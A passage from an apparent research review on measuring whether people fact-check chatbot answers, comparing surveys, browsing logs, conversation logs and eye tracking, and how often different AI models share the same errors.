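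F-Secure sells security software, so it benefits if people worry about chatbots. It surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026, of whom between 1,045 and 1,165 answered as AI users, depending on the question. It found that 29.9% check regularly, 34.6% only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. F-Secure combines the last two groups and reports that 70.1% check "only sometimes, rarely, or never". Combining the first two instead gives 64.5% who check at least sometimes, which is much closer to Kelley and colleagues' 75%.

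A university source gives a similar picture. The Reuters Institute is a research centre at Oxford that studies journalism. According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen an AI-written answer in their search results said they always or often click its links, and another 37% said they sometimes do. The cut-off matters more than the choice of survey:

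| Survey | Who is in the percentage | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | 890 people with a usable answer | 13% "always" check | 75% at least sometimes |
| F-Secure | Chatbot users | 29.9% regularly check | 64.5% at least sometimes |
| Reuters Institute | People who saw AI answers in search | 33% always or often click | 70% at least sometimes |

Using the same loose cut-off for both surveys shrinks the gap between F-Secure and Kelley and colleagues from 45 percentage points to about 10. Sampling error is about 3 points for each survey, so chance probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. The Reuters Institute's figures deserve more weight than F-Secure's because they don't come from a security vendor, but they concern links in search results, and people can click a link without wanting to check anything.

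#### What respondents took "checking" to mean

The remaining 10 points may come from how Kelley and colleagues asked. They used an open question about whether people check AI results and, if so, why and how, and one of the researchers sorted the answers. Of the 890 usable answers, 250 were a plain "yes", which doesn't indicate how often someone checks but still counted toward the 75%. Another 117 people said "always", and 216 said rarely or not at all.

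The earlier questions could also have raised the figure. Respondents had just estimated how often AI makes mistakes in general and how often it makes each of five kinds of mistake, so they may have been slightly embarrassed to write that they don't check. Three of the five authors work at Google, which makes Gemini, though it isn't obvious which result would suit the company.

People also described very different things as checking. Some looked for bad grammar, an unsuitable tone or an answer that had missed the point. One wrote, "I normally read through the results", and looked further only if something seemed off. Only 226 people (25%) described checking in the strict sense, which is comparing the results with other sources. Those who wrote only "yes" may have made such comparisons too, so the share who consult another source at least sometimes could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

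This may explain much of why Yun and Bickmore's figure is lower, at 19%. They asked whether people had taken any action to *cross-check* the information, which suggests using a second source. With only 63 chatbot users, the plausible range for their figure is about 11% to 30%, which includes Kelley and colleagues' 25%. The cut-off can't explain the low figure, because a single cross-check in the past year was apparently enough for a "yes".

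Yun and Bickmore also ran their survey a year earlier than the other one, in May 2024, and asked an international group of online workers only about health. A third of the chatbot users had asked a chatbot about diet and a third about fitness, topics on which many people may see little need for a second opinion.

#### How many chances people had to check

Yun and Bickmore asked the same question about other sources of health information, and 144 of 291 search engine users, or 49%, had cross-checked what they found. The question was whether people had ever checked, so the figure could be higher for search engines than for chatbots just because people used search engines more, even if they were equally careful with both. Suppose that everyone checks one answer in ten, whatever the source. Someone who got two health answers from a chatbot that year would have a 19% chance of checking at least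 one, and someone who got six or seven from a search engine would have a chance of about 50%.

The same problem affects disposition questions. In one of Lau and colleagues' samples, people who used AI more often had higher verification scores, with a correlation of 0.23. But F-Secure found that 58.1% of people who use chatbots several times a day said they don't question an answer that sounds right, compared with 44.1% of weekly users. Both findings can be true, because a heavy user has many opportunities to check and can honestly agree that she "sometimes" consults other sources, even if she doesn't check most answers.

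People answering a habit question also have to average over everything they do with a chatbot. In the F-Secure survey, 41.4% of those who use chatbots for many kinds of task said they rarely or never check, compared with 25.8% of those who use them only for certain tasks or simple ones. The first group may be less careful, or its members may be counting uses that don't need checking, such as asking for jokes or dinner ideas.

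#### Small changes of wording

F-Secure's results show how much answers depend on the way the question is asked. When users picked from a list of risky behaviours, only 30.9% admitted to having relied on an answer without checking it. Yet 70.1% said they check sometimes at most, and most of them have presumably relied on an unchecked answer at some point. People may overlook items in a long list or avoid selecting embarrassing ones. They were more willing to accept responsibility in principle, with 89.5% saying that checking was fully or mostly up to them. This is one reason to be wary of the statement about importance in Lau and colleagues' scale, which people can agree with whether or not they check.

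It is also unclear whether the 35.5% who rarely or never check were asked about all chatbot answers or only confident ones. F-Secure's chart refers to chatbot answers in general, but its summary limits the figure to answers "that sound confident". If respondents read the narrower wording, the figure doesn't apply to hesitant answers, which people might check more.

Asking people whether they click links is less vague than asking whether they "check", but it measures something else. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a British survey by Ipsos say they click through to links. The survey was for a publishers' association, whose members lose visitors when people don't click. People also click for many reasons. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey on news, 44% of the chatbot users who click through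 said they do so to verify facts, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*.

#### Who is in the percentage

Two reports of the same 2026 survey give different figures for how many people "always or often" click through from a chatbot to the original news source, because they count shares of different groups. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, gives 42% of chatbot users, meaning people who get news from chatbots. The Decoder gives 4% of all respondents in 27 markets. The figures are consistent, since about 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%.

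The choice of denominator can change other results just as much. Yun and Bickmore's 12 people are 19% of those who used chatbots for health information but 4% of all 297 respondents. Kelley and colleagues' 669 checkers are 75% of those with a usable answer and 45% of the 1,503 people in the survey. The 75% figure is fairer because 951 people answered the question and 950 had said they used generative AI at least rarely, so most of those who didn't answer probably had nothing to check.

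In the United States, halving a share of chatbot users gives a rough share of all adults. The Next Web (2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in February use chatbots. If 30% of users check regularly, about 15% of adults do. The other 85% include many people who never use a chatbot, and it would be wrong to call those people careless.

### A model set of questions

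A researcher could avoid most of these problems by asking about particular answers and using numbers. The first five questions below suit a general survey, the sixth follows a fact-checking task, and the last measures disposition.

1. "In the past seven days, did you ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for any factual information?" This establishes the denominator. People can remember a week better than a year, and "factual information" leaves out pictures, jokes and drafts of emails. The researcher can then report results both for users and for everyone.

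2. "About how many times did you do this: once, 2 to 5 times, 6 to 20 times, or more?" This shows how many chances people had to check. Pew Research Center (2026) uses options such as "several times a day" to ask how often people interact with AI, and these work well for measuring use. They would work badly for checking. Someone who checks once a day may be checking her only answer or one of fifty.

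3. "Think of the most recent answer. Some people use an answer as it is, and others look further. Did you look at a linked page, search online, or consult anything or anyone else to find out whether it was right?" The options are yes, no and can't remember. The introduction makes both choices sound normal, which should reduce the pressure to say yes. The examples replace the word "check", so people who only reread the answer or relied on memory know to say no. If 20% say yes, the researcher can report that 20% of users checked their latest answer, without having to interpret "sometimes".

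4. "Of your last five factual answers from a chatbot, for how many did you do this?" This is for people who had at least five. Many will have to estimate, but two people who answer "two" at least mean the same thing.

5. "How much would it have mattered if the most recent answer had been wrong?" Several of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they skip checking when the task is unimportant. This question separates them from people who skip it when a mistake could hurt. It comes after the questions about checking because people who have just called an answer important may not want to admit that they didn't check it.

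6. "Before you marked this statement, did you open its link, search online, or consult anything or anyone else about it?" The researcher shows each of the twelve statements again and asks for a yes or no each time. This gives a count from 0 to 12 and shows which statements people checked. The instructions should promise that the answers won't affect payment, especially if participants have read that they needn't use other tools.

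7. The five verification statements from Lau and colleagues' scale, with two or three in the opposite direction. These are for ranking people, not for estimating how often they check. The best time to ask is several days before or after the task, so that neither influences the other.

Any questions about how often AI makes mistakes should come at the very end, after people have reported what they did.

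## Recording checks as they happen

Recording what people do avoids relying on their memory or their willingness to admit they skipped a check. But every recording method misses some checks. Suppose Carla doubts the chatbot's statement about Mallory. She opens the link under it, runs a web search in a new tab, and asks another chatbot on her phone. A log of link clicks would show only that she opened the link. A browser extension would also record the search but not what she did on her phone, and neither would show whether she read anything.

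### Clicks on the chatbot's links

The simplest method is to log clicks on the links in a chatbot's answer. The researcher controls the page where the answer appears, so a short script can record which link a participant clicked and when. Participants don't have to install anything, and few will think about the log while they work, so logging probably changes their behaviour very little.

The log records nothing after the click, so the entry is the same whether Carla reads the linked page for five minutes or closes it at once. It also misses every check that doesn't start from one of the chatbot's links, which can be nearly all of them. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 199 participants answered six questions each and made about 2,000 visits to pages other than AI tools. Only about 20 of those visits (1%) were to pages the chatbot had linked to. A researcher who logged only link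 clicks would have concluded that hardly anyone checked.

The web search button below the chatbot probably drew some people away from the links. Without it, they might have clicked more of them.

### Signs that a participant left the page

A survey page can record when a participant switches to another tab or window, how long she is away, how long she spends on each claim, and whether she copies any text. This costs little and works for thousands of people, but the signs are ambiguous. Forty seconds away could be a web search or a reply to an email, and someone who checks on her phone never leaves the page. Combining signs makes them easier to interpret. A participant who copies the name "Karen Schreiber", leaves for forty seconds and then marks the claim Incorrect has probably looked Schreiber up. Participants who don't know about the recording have no reason to act differently because of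 it. However, some survey sites warn people not to switch tabs, which would discourage them from checking.

In *User-Driven Fact-Checking Behavior, Motivational Barriers and Expertise Asymmetry in Health Communication*, Artemenko, Koltsova and Terpilovskii (2026) relied on indirect signs of outside checking in an experiment with 1,843 people. Participants could look things up elsewhere while judging whether health statements were true. The statements did not come from a chatbot, so the study can't show whether people check chatbots more or less than other sources.

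People who put more effort into checking classified the statements more accurately. Media professionals benefited more from checking than laypeople did, while the results for medical professionals were inconsistent. The researchers take this as a sign that general skill at verifying information matters and that subject knowledge is not a reliable substitute.

In one condition, participants could earn money for accuracy, but they neither checked more nor answered more accurately. The indirect signs used to measure checking might miss a small increase. But accuracy didn't rise either, so the payment probably made little difference, although a larger payment might have more effect.

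### A browser extension

Yazan and colleagues wrote a Chrome extension, a small program added to the browser, that recorded the address of whichever tab a participant was using, from the first question to the last. It did not record cursor movements or anything people did within a page. The survey separately logged participants' messages to the chatbot and their clicks on the search button.

The researchers considered asking participants after each question whether they had used another source, but decided against it because the extra questions might tire people and some might not answer honestly. Web addresses also contain more information than a yes or no, since they distinguish an encyclopaedia from an email inbox.

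#### From addresses to counts

The researchers sorted the addresses into AI sources, which were other chatbots and the AI summaries and AI modes of search engines, and non-AI sources, which were everything else. For each question, they counted how many addresses of each type a participant had visited. If Carla opened a page of ordinary search results, two articles and another chatbot, she would have three non-AI visits and one AI visit.

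A high count of page visits doesn't necessarily mean careful checking. Someone who opens ten useless pages has a higher count than someone who finds the answer on the first. One participant visited 27 non-AI pages for a single question, and one visited 28 AI pages. Pressing the search button, glancing at the results and going back would also count as a non-AI visit.

The two groups are hard to separate because Google often puts an AI summary above its ordinary results. The researchers first linked the search button to DuckDuckGo Lite, which has no AI summaries, but people in a pilot study ignored the button and went to Google. So they linked it to Google's "web" tab instead, which leaves the summary out. Participants could still switch to the ordinary results, and the extension recorded the new address when they did, but the researchers couldn't tell from the address whether someone read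 the summary or scrolled past it.

#### Who used which sources

Most participants either visited at least one non-AI page for each of the six questions (82 people) or never visited one (63 people). The other 54 visited non-AI pages for about three questions on average.

Participants visited a non-AI page for 55% of the questions they faced. Of the 199 participants, 145 did so either for every question or for none. If everyone had been equally likely to visit one on every question, only about 7 people would have fallen into those two groups.

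| Source | Participants who never used it |
|---|---|
| Non-AI pages | 32% |
| AI pages | 59% |
| Messages to the study's chatbot | 60% |
| Pages of either type | 28% |
| Any page or chatbot message | 13% |

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the last row and report that 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool. That figure includes people who only asked the same chatbot a follow-up question. If only page visits count, the share who never checked rises from 13% to 28%, or about 55 people, 29 of whom had only messaged the chatbot.

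The researchers' exclusions also affect these figures. They collected data from 231 people and removed 32, including people who failed attention checks, people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, and people who gave almost identical ratings throughout and used no source. This is a reasonable way to remove careless responses, but it also removes people who don't check. If all 32 had used no source, including them would have raised the 13% to 25%.

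#### How much of the variation lies between people

The researchers used a logistic mixed model to predict whether a participant would visit a non-AI page on a given question. A logistic model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and a mixed model can allow each person to have their own general tendency. Each person can be pictured as having some inclination to check each question, and as checking when that inclination rises above zero. The inclination has one part that depends on measured influences, such as trust in chatbots, one that stays the same across a person's questions, and one that varies randomly between questions.

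The part that stays the same for each person had a variance of 28.50 across participants. The random part has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. This number doesn't come from the data. Researchers can see whether someone checked but not how strong the inclination was, so the scale has no natural unit. A logistic model sets the unit by assuming that the random part follows the standard logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3. The share of the variation that lies between people is therefore

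28.50 / (28.50 + 3.29) = 28.50 / 31.79 ≈ 0.90.

About 90% of the variation that the measured influences don't explain comes from differences between people. The estimated variance between questions was zero. The same calculation gives about 87% for both visits to AI pages and messages to the chatbot.

The 90% describes the imagined inclination, not the share of people who behaved the same way on every question. With the other influences at their baseline, a person whose tendency is one standard deviation above average would visit a non-AI page more than 99% of the time, and a person one standard deviation below average would do so less than 1% of the time.

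These results can't show whether some people habitually check claims and others don't, because participants answered all six questions in one session, which took about 20 minutes on average. Someone who decided at the start to look everything up for this study would produce the same record as someone who does so every day. The questions were also similarly obscure, with average familiarity ratings between 1.7 and 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. People might be more selective if they faced a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar topics. Repeating the task with the same people a month later would show how much of the difference between them lasts.

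Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor of whether people visited a non-AI page. With each additional standard deviation of trust, the odds of a visit fell by about 93%. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so someone who looked up the answers and found three mistakes in the chatbot's claims may have trusted it less because she checked.

People were more likely to visit a non-AI page when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but whether its answer was right had no detectable effect on these visits.

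#### What the extension missed

Yazan and colleagues say most people abandoned the survey after the introduction because of the extension. Those who stayed were willing to let researchers see their browsing, and may check more or less than those who left. The figures of 82 and 63 are therefore poor estimates of how many people in the general population always or never check.

Participants could also view the recorded addresses and delete any they didn't want to share. This protects their privacy, but a deleted visit looks the same as no visit in the data. The researchers mention that some people may have completed the survey in a separate browser window to avoid tracking. The recording would also miss any checks made on a phone.

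These gaps make people appear to check less than they did. But participants probably checked more than they would at home, because they had a search button and knew they were being recorded. Page visits didn't fall noticeably during the session, so if being watched made people more careful, the effect didn't wear off within 20 minutes. Participants did send the chatbot fewer messages as the session went on, which the researchers attribute to fatigue.

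### What the same people said they did

After the task, participants answered an open question about how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues sorted the answers into three groups:

| Pattern | Number who described it | Number with this record for non-AI pages |
|---|---|---|
| Always checking | 33 | 82 |
| Checking selectively | 115 | 54 |
| Not checking, or not mentioning it | 51 | 63 |

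These self-described groups don't match the recorded behaviour well, although the researchers say the two align because both differ from person to person. Only 54 people visited non-AI pages selectively, so at least 61 of the 115 who described selective checking visited them on every question or on none. At least 49 of the 82 people who visited non-AI pages on every question didn't describe themselves as always checking.

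This doesn't prove that people misreported what they did. The question was about how they decided, so someone could check every answer and write only about which sources seemed convincing. A person who looks things up "when I don't know the topic" could honestly call herself selective and still check all six questions, since hardly anyone knew these topics. Others may have described what they usually do with chatbots.

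The table also includes only visits to non-AI pages. Someone who used another chatbot on two questions and visited no other pages would appear in the bottom row, even though she checked selectively. This explains little of the mismatch, because only about eight people visited AI pages and no others.

If the researchers had asked about each question separately at the end of the task, they could have compared each answer with the record for that question.

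### Browsing panels

A browsing panel is a group of people who let a research organisation record the websites they visit, often for months. Its main advantage is that members browse as they normally would, without being given a task, a list of claims or a search button. They know they are being recorded, but they probably think about it less than someone who has just installed an extension for a short study.

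Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults for March 2025. Google produced an AI summary for 12,593 of their 68,879 unique searches, or 18%. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

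The researchers had to infer the clicks, because the app recorded only web addresses and times. In April they ran the same searches again and collected the links on the first page of results, including up to three from each AI summary. If the address a person visited right after a search matched one of those links, the researchers counted it as a click. When a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they attributed the click to the summary. They would have missed clicks on a summary's fourth source, and some summaries may have changed between March and April.

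This method can also miss checks that don't use the links. If someone reads a summary and then searches for the same claim in different words, Pew Research Center records that she kept searching Google. If she instead types in the address of a medical site she trusts, it records that she left Google for another site. Around two-thirds of all searches ended in one of these two ways, and nobody knows how many of them involved a check. The method can count clicks that aren't checks too, since some people click a source because they want to read more. The 1% therefore measures only how often people follow a summary's links, which is one way to check it.

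Even so, the figure is much lower than people's own reports suggest. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 33% of people who had seen AI answers in their search results said they always or often click the links. If a third of searchers clicked a link in one summary out of three, the rest never clicked, and everyone searched equally often, people would click on about 11% of visits. The two studies covered different people, but the size of the difference suggests that many people overestimate how often they click.

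The summary may not account for the whole difference between 8% and 15%, because Google shows summaries more often for some searches than others. It shows them for 60% of searches that begin with a question word such as "who" or "why", and people who ask a simple question may be less likely to open a page anyway.

### Conversation logs

Chatbot companies can look for checking in their records of what users type. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 classified which of 11 behaviours each conversation contained, including checking facts and claims that matter. It found this checking in 8.7% of conversations. The rate was 5.5% when Claude produced code, a document or another "artifact", and 9.2% when it didn't.

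Nobody gave these users a task, so the study didn't prompt them to check. But the log contains only the conversation, so it doesn't show when a user opens a new tab, asks a colleague or looks in a book unless she mentions it to Claude. A user who types "Are you sure about that date?" might appear to be checking, although she has consulted only the chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges that users may check facts silently and may test code or share drafts outside the chat. This could explain some of the lower rate for artifacts.

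The 8.7% is not comparable with the share of claims people check in an experiment. The sample includes only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out people who ask just one question. It also includes conversations that may have had little to check, such as help with the tone of an email. And the classifier gives each conversation a single yes or no, so checking one claim out of fifty counts the same as checking the only claim.

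Small classification errors could greatly affect a figure this low. If the model found checking in 3% of the conversations that had none, about a third of the 8.7% would be mistakes.

Other researchers would struggle to repeat the analysis with a stricter definition. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic says that a handful of companies hold most of the data on real conversations, and that public collections contain more casual use. In a pilot that year, three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations, and the company collected the data for them. A similar arrangement could let researchers count checks per factual claim, though it would still miss checks made outside the chat.

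### Eye tracking

An eye tracker uses a camera to estimate where on the screen someone is looking. It can help with a problem all the other methods share, that people can open a page without reading it. If Carla opens the column about Everest, an eye tracker could show whether she looked at the sentence about the 1922 expedition's highest point or only at the later one about Mallory possibly reaching the summit. It could also show that she looked at the name of a source under the chatbot's answer without clicking it. Looking at the name suggests some interest in the evidence, but she hasn't consulted the source.

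Eye tracking shows which sentences people look at but not whether they understand them, and it misses anything they read on their phones. People usually have to come to a laboratory to use accurate equipment, which keeps samples small. Participants who know a camera is following their eyes may also read more carefully than usual. Mouse movements, which Ouyang and Narechania recorded, are cheaper to collect but less precise, because people read without moving the pointer and sometimes leave it on a link by accident.

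Eye tracking is most useful alongside another record. A researcher could track the eyes of thirty people, find out how often they read the pages they open, and use the result to interpret page visits from a much larger group.

### How well reports matched records before chatbots

Researchers doubted self-reports of checking long before people used chatbots. Flanagin and Metzger (2007), in *The Role of Site Features, User Attributes, and Information Verification Behaviors*, studied how 574 people judged the credibility of websites. People who said they verified information more tended to be observed verifying it less. People with more experience of the internet also reported verifying more. Estrada (2007) wrote in *UCSB Communication Professors Study Credibility and Contemporary Media*, an article for the researchers' university, that people generally reported verifying information but that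 observation suggested otherwise.

Perhaps experienced users thought of themselves as careful but also felt able to judge a website at a glance. Whatever the reason, the study shows that researchers shouldn't assume the people who report the most checking actually do the most. But it is almost twenty years old and looked at a very different web, so it can't show how accurately people report checking a chatbot.

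There is much more evidence on how accurately people report their phone and social media use. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 66 comparisons from 44 studies and found a correlation of 0.38 between self-reported and logged use. Self-reports therefore accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use.

Average self-reports were unreliable too. In 49 comparisons, they were within 5% of the logged average only three times, too high 23 times and too low 23 times. Researchers therefore can't assume that individual errors will cancel out in a large sample, or know in advance whether the average will be too high or too low. When people report how often they check claims, though, social desirability bias makes overestimates more likely.

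If people report checking about as accurately as they report media use, researchers who rely on self-reports will find it hard to detect whether checking helps. Suppose the true correlation between checking and accuracy is 0.30, and self-reports correlate at 0.38 with actual checking. The expected correlation between reported checking and accuracy would then be about 0.30 × 0.38, or 0.11. A researcher would need about 600 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 85 for a correlation of 0.30.

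This calculation assumes that errors in self-reports are unrelated to accuracy, which may not be true. *Who Is Exposed to News* (2020) found that people's reports of which news stories they had selected depended partly on whether the headlines contained political cues. Errors in reporting checks could also be systematic. If people who judge claims well also like to think of themselves as careful, they may exaggerate their checking more than others do, which could inflate the correlation between reported checking and accuracy.

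## Counting the methods people use

Researchers count how many methods each person uses because two people who check equally often may do it in different ways. Someone who only opens the chatbot's links will miss an error that the linked page repeats, but may catch it by also running a web search.

### From tick boxes to a score

Lau and colleagues produced their count in three steps:

1. After judging the twelve statements, participants ticked every method they had used to verify them. The options were the source links provided, online search engines, other AI tools, and "others", with a space to say what.
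2. The researchers read what people had written under "others" and rejected the ten answers about prior knowledge, but not the one about asking a friend.
3. They added up the remaining ticks, which gave each person a score from 0 to 4.

Suppose Ben ticks the source links and "others", and writes that he remembered Hillary and Tenzing from school. He scores only 1 because his "others" answer is rejected. Rejecting the ten answers lowered the average score of the 191 participants by only about 0.05, but more people might have ticked memory if it had been listed.

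Some researchers count judgement as a method. *What Prompts Suspicions About Information Integrity?* (Bucy, Prettyman and Amazeen, 2024) includes relying on one's own judgement of a source among the ways people verify news, alongside searching the web and asking people they trust. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people using web search and a chatbot, the most common verification tactic was a subjective judgement, made without consulting another source. Lau and colleagues' rule would exclude that tactic.

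The score leaves out how often a person used each method, on which claims, in what order and how well. Suppose Carla clicks one broken link and runs one search, while Ana reads all six relevant pages and searches for each of the six statements that have no usable evidence. Both score 2, because each used two methods. The "others" box also adds one point at most, so a participant who asks a friend and looks in an encyclopaedia scores the same as one who only asks a friend.

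This limits what the link between the questionnaire and the score can show. A slope of 0.15 means that among people who score one point higher on the questionnaire, about one in seven uses an extra method, on average, and that method could be a single search or a dozen searches.

### The methods people name

The survey in *When Should I Trust This?* shows which methods are most common in daily life. In May 2025, 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month rated how often they took each of seven steps to verify an answer, from never to always. They were recruited from YouGov's online panel.

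| Step in the survey | How common it was | Matching box in the twelve-claim task |
|---|---|---|
| Look up more information online | One of the three most common | Search engines |
| Review the sources the AI provides | One of the three most common | Source links |
| Check what others have said online | One of the three most common | Search engines or "others" |
| Discuss it with a friend, colleague or relative | In between | "Others" |
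| Discuss it with someone who has expertise | In between | "Others" |
| Compare answers from several chatbots | One of the two least common | Other AI tools |
| Ask the AI for a confidence rating | One of the two least common | None |

People most often check a chatbot's claims against web pages, including those the chatbot cites, and seldom against a second chatbot. Asking a chatbot how confident it is isn't strictly a check.

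The number of options on the list affects how many methods a person seems to use. Suppose Carla opens the link, searches the web, reads a forum, and asks both her brother and a mountaineer. She has taken five of the seven steps in the survey. In the twelve-claim task she would probably score 3, because the forum would count as part of her search and her brother and the mountaineer would both fall under "others". Counts are therefore comparable only if they come from the same list. A list also reminds people of methods they might not mention when answering an open question, such as the one Kelley and colleagues asked.

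According to the researchers, 94.7% of respondents verified answers some but not all of the time, 39 people never did, and 14 always did. The survey didn't ask how often people check overall, so these groups presumably come from the seven ratings. If so, someone who always opens the links but never asks an expert could be in the same group as someone whose only check was once asking a friend.

The ranking of methods may differ between age groups. The Reuters Institute's *How public checks information it thinks might be wrong* covers suspect information in general, not just chatbot answers. It found that people aged 18 to 34 were much more likely than older people to say they would rely on AI chatbots, social media or comments from other users. The average age in the YouGov survey was 46, so a younger sample might compare chatbots more often.

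People's methods also depend on what they ask a chatbot to do. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, people said they checked facts, numbers and material for work, and 36.6% said they checked creative ideas. Mathematical errors and invented references most often led them to check. A calculator can catch a wrong sum but is little help with an invented reference, which a person can look up in a library catalogue. Lau and colleagues' statements were all factual, so their count doesn't show how people check a calculation.

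### Methods per person and methods per claim

Counting methods over a whole session can make people look more thorough than they were on any one claim. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, logged which tools 22 people used to check an article about the film industry. The article was not a chatbot's answer, but the log shows the tools used on each claim, which Lau and colleagues' tick boxes don't.

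Participants had a dataset of 1,724 films and a panel of four tools beside the article. Auto Check used AI to give a verdict on a claim, and AI Chat answered questions and could search the web. Table Explorer let people sort and filter the data themselves, and Chart Builder let them draw charts from it.

Over the whole session, participants used 3.7 of the four tools on average, and nobody used fewer than three. The figures for individual claims are much lower:

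| Tool | Share of the 156 claims on which people used it |
|---|---|
| Chart Builder | 67.3% |
| AI Chat | 58.3% |
| Auto Check | 57.7% |
| Table Explorer | 28.8% |

These percentages add up to 212%. A claim counts once for every tool someone used on it, so the average was about 2.1 tools per claim.

The 156 claims are those participants highlighted, or let the AI highlight, and didn't dismiss. The researchers reconstructed the order of tools for 131 of them. If participants used no tools on the other 25, the average for the claims they checked was about 2.5. Researchers should therefore say whether an average includes unchecked claims.

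The study's design encouraged people to use several tools. Participants first had a guided tour and practised with each tool, and the researchers wrote six claims into the article so that no single tool would be enough to check them all. Most participants were also comfortable with charts and used AI every day. At home, without the panel or training, people would probably use fewer tools.

It is also unclear what counted as using a tool. According to the log, all 22 participants used Chart Builder, but the researchers describe one who found charts too much mental effort and avoided the tool entirely. They describe another who never used AI to verify a claim, which is impossible if everyone used at least three tools, because only two of the four work without AI. Perhaps the log counted opening a tool as using it.

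Using many tools did not guarantee a correct verdict. Participants judged misleading claims that the researchers had written and called them misleading only 15 times out of 29. Auto Check did so 12 times out of 29.

### When a second method adds little evidence

People often treat agreement between sources as a sign that a claim is true. Ten of the 22 participants in the film study said agreement between tools helped them decide when to stop checking. When Yazan and colleagues asked people how they had chosen their answers, the most common theme was agreement between several sources.

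A second source's agreement is stronger evidence for a claim when that source rarely agrees with false claims. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, 50 true and 50 false, and a user asks a second AI tool about each one. The tool agrees with 45 of the 50 true claims (90%).

If a user checks 100 claims, half of them true, against a source, the source might agree with 45 of the true ones. If it also agrees with 10% of the false claims, or 5, then 45 of the 50 claims it agrees with are true, and its agreement raises her belief in a claim from 50% to 90%. If it agrees with 60% of the false claims, or 30, then only 45 of the 75 claims it agrees with are true, and its agreement raises her belief to 60%. A count of methods would give her the same score in both cases, because she used the same method.

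In general, if *p* is the user's belief before asking, *a* is the share of true claims the tool agrees with, and *f* is the share of false claims it agrees with, then

belief after agreement = *p a* / (*p a* + (1 − *p*) *f*).

Disagreement is still useful when *f* is high. If *f* is 60%, the tool rejects 5 true claims and 20 false ones, so a rejected claim has an 80% chance of being false. When a second AI tool shares many of the chatbot's errors, its disagreement is therefore more informative than its agreement.

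#### How often AI tools make the same mistake

When a question has many possible answers, a second tool can also get it wrong without repeating the chatbot's error. Researchers have measured how often both get the same question wrong and, when they do, how often they give the same wrong answer.

*HalluScore* (2026) measured how often pairs of models gave false answers to the same questions. The overlap was 61.6% between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, and 65.8% between two DeepSeek models. GPT-5 made fewer errors, and its errors overlapped less with those of other models.

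*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models choose the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger one. Random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

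Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure covers all the models that failed a question rather than pairs of models, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60%.

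These results give a rough idea of *f*. Suppose the second tool also fails on half of the questions that the chatbot gets wrong. If 60% of those failures repeat the chatbot's wrong answer, *f* is 30%, and agreement raises belief from 50% to 75%. If 87% do, *f* is about 44%, and belief rises to 67%.

#### True-or-false claims

A true-or-false claim leaves only one way to be wrong, so the calculation is simpler. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, judge the same claims. They express the share of false claims that two models both accept as

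*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and only *p*₁*p*₂ remains. If both models accept the same share, *p*, then dividing by *p* gives the chance that one accepts a false claim the other has accepted:

*f* = *p* + ρ(1 − *p*).

The average correlation between the models' written verdicts was 0.25. Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would then have an *f* of 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90, or about 33%. In the example with 100 claims, agreement would raise belief to 73%, compared with 90% if the errors were unrelated. The researchers also found that up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false, close to the pessimistic case in the example.

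#### Does a different company's chatbot help?

Switching to another company's chatbot to check a claim seems to help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between model families than within them (0.26 compared with 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and rose slightly under another method of analysis. These figures come from the models' internal activity, not their written verdicts, so they are indirect evidence about what a user would see.

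In the Colombian study, Claude Opus gave answers more like Gemini's than like Claude Sonnet's. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to share errors, even when different companies had made the models. Better chatbots make fewer mistakes, but a second chatbot may be less likely to catch those that remain. This may not be true of every model, since GPT-5's errors in *HalluScore* were more distinctive.

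Asking the same chatbot again helps even less. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed an experiment in which each model answered the same difficult questions 50 times. GPT-4.1, an older model, often gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

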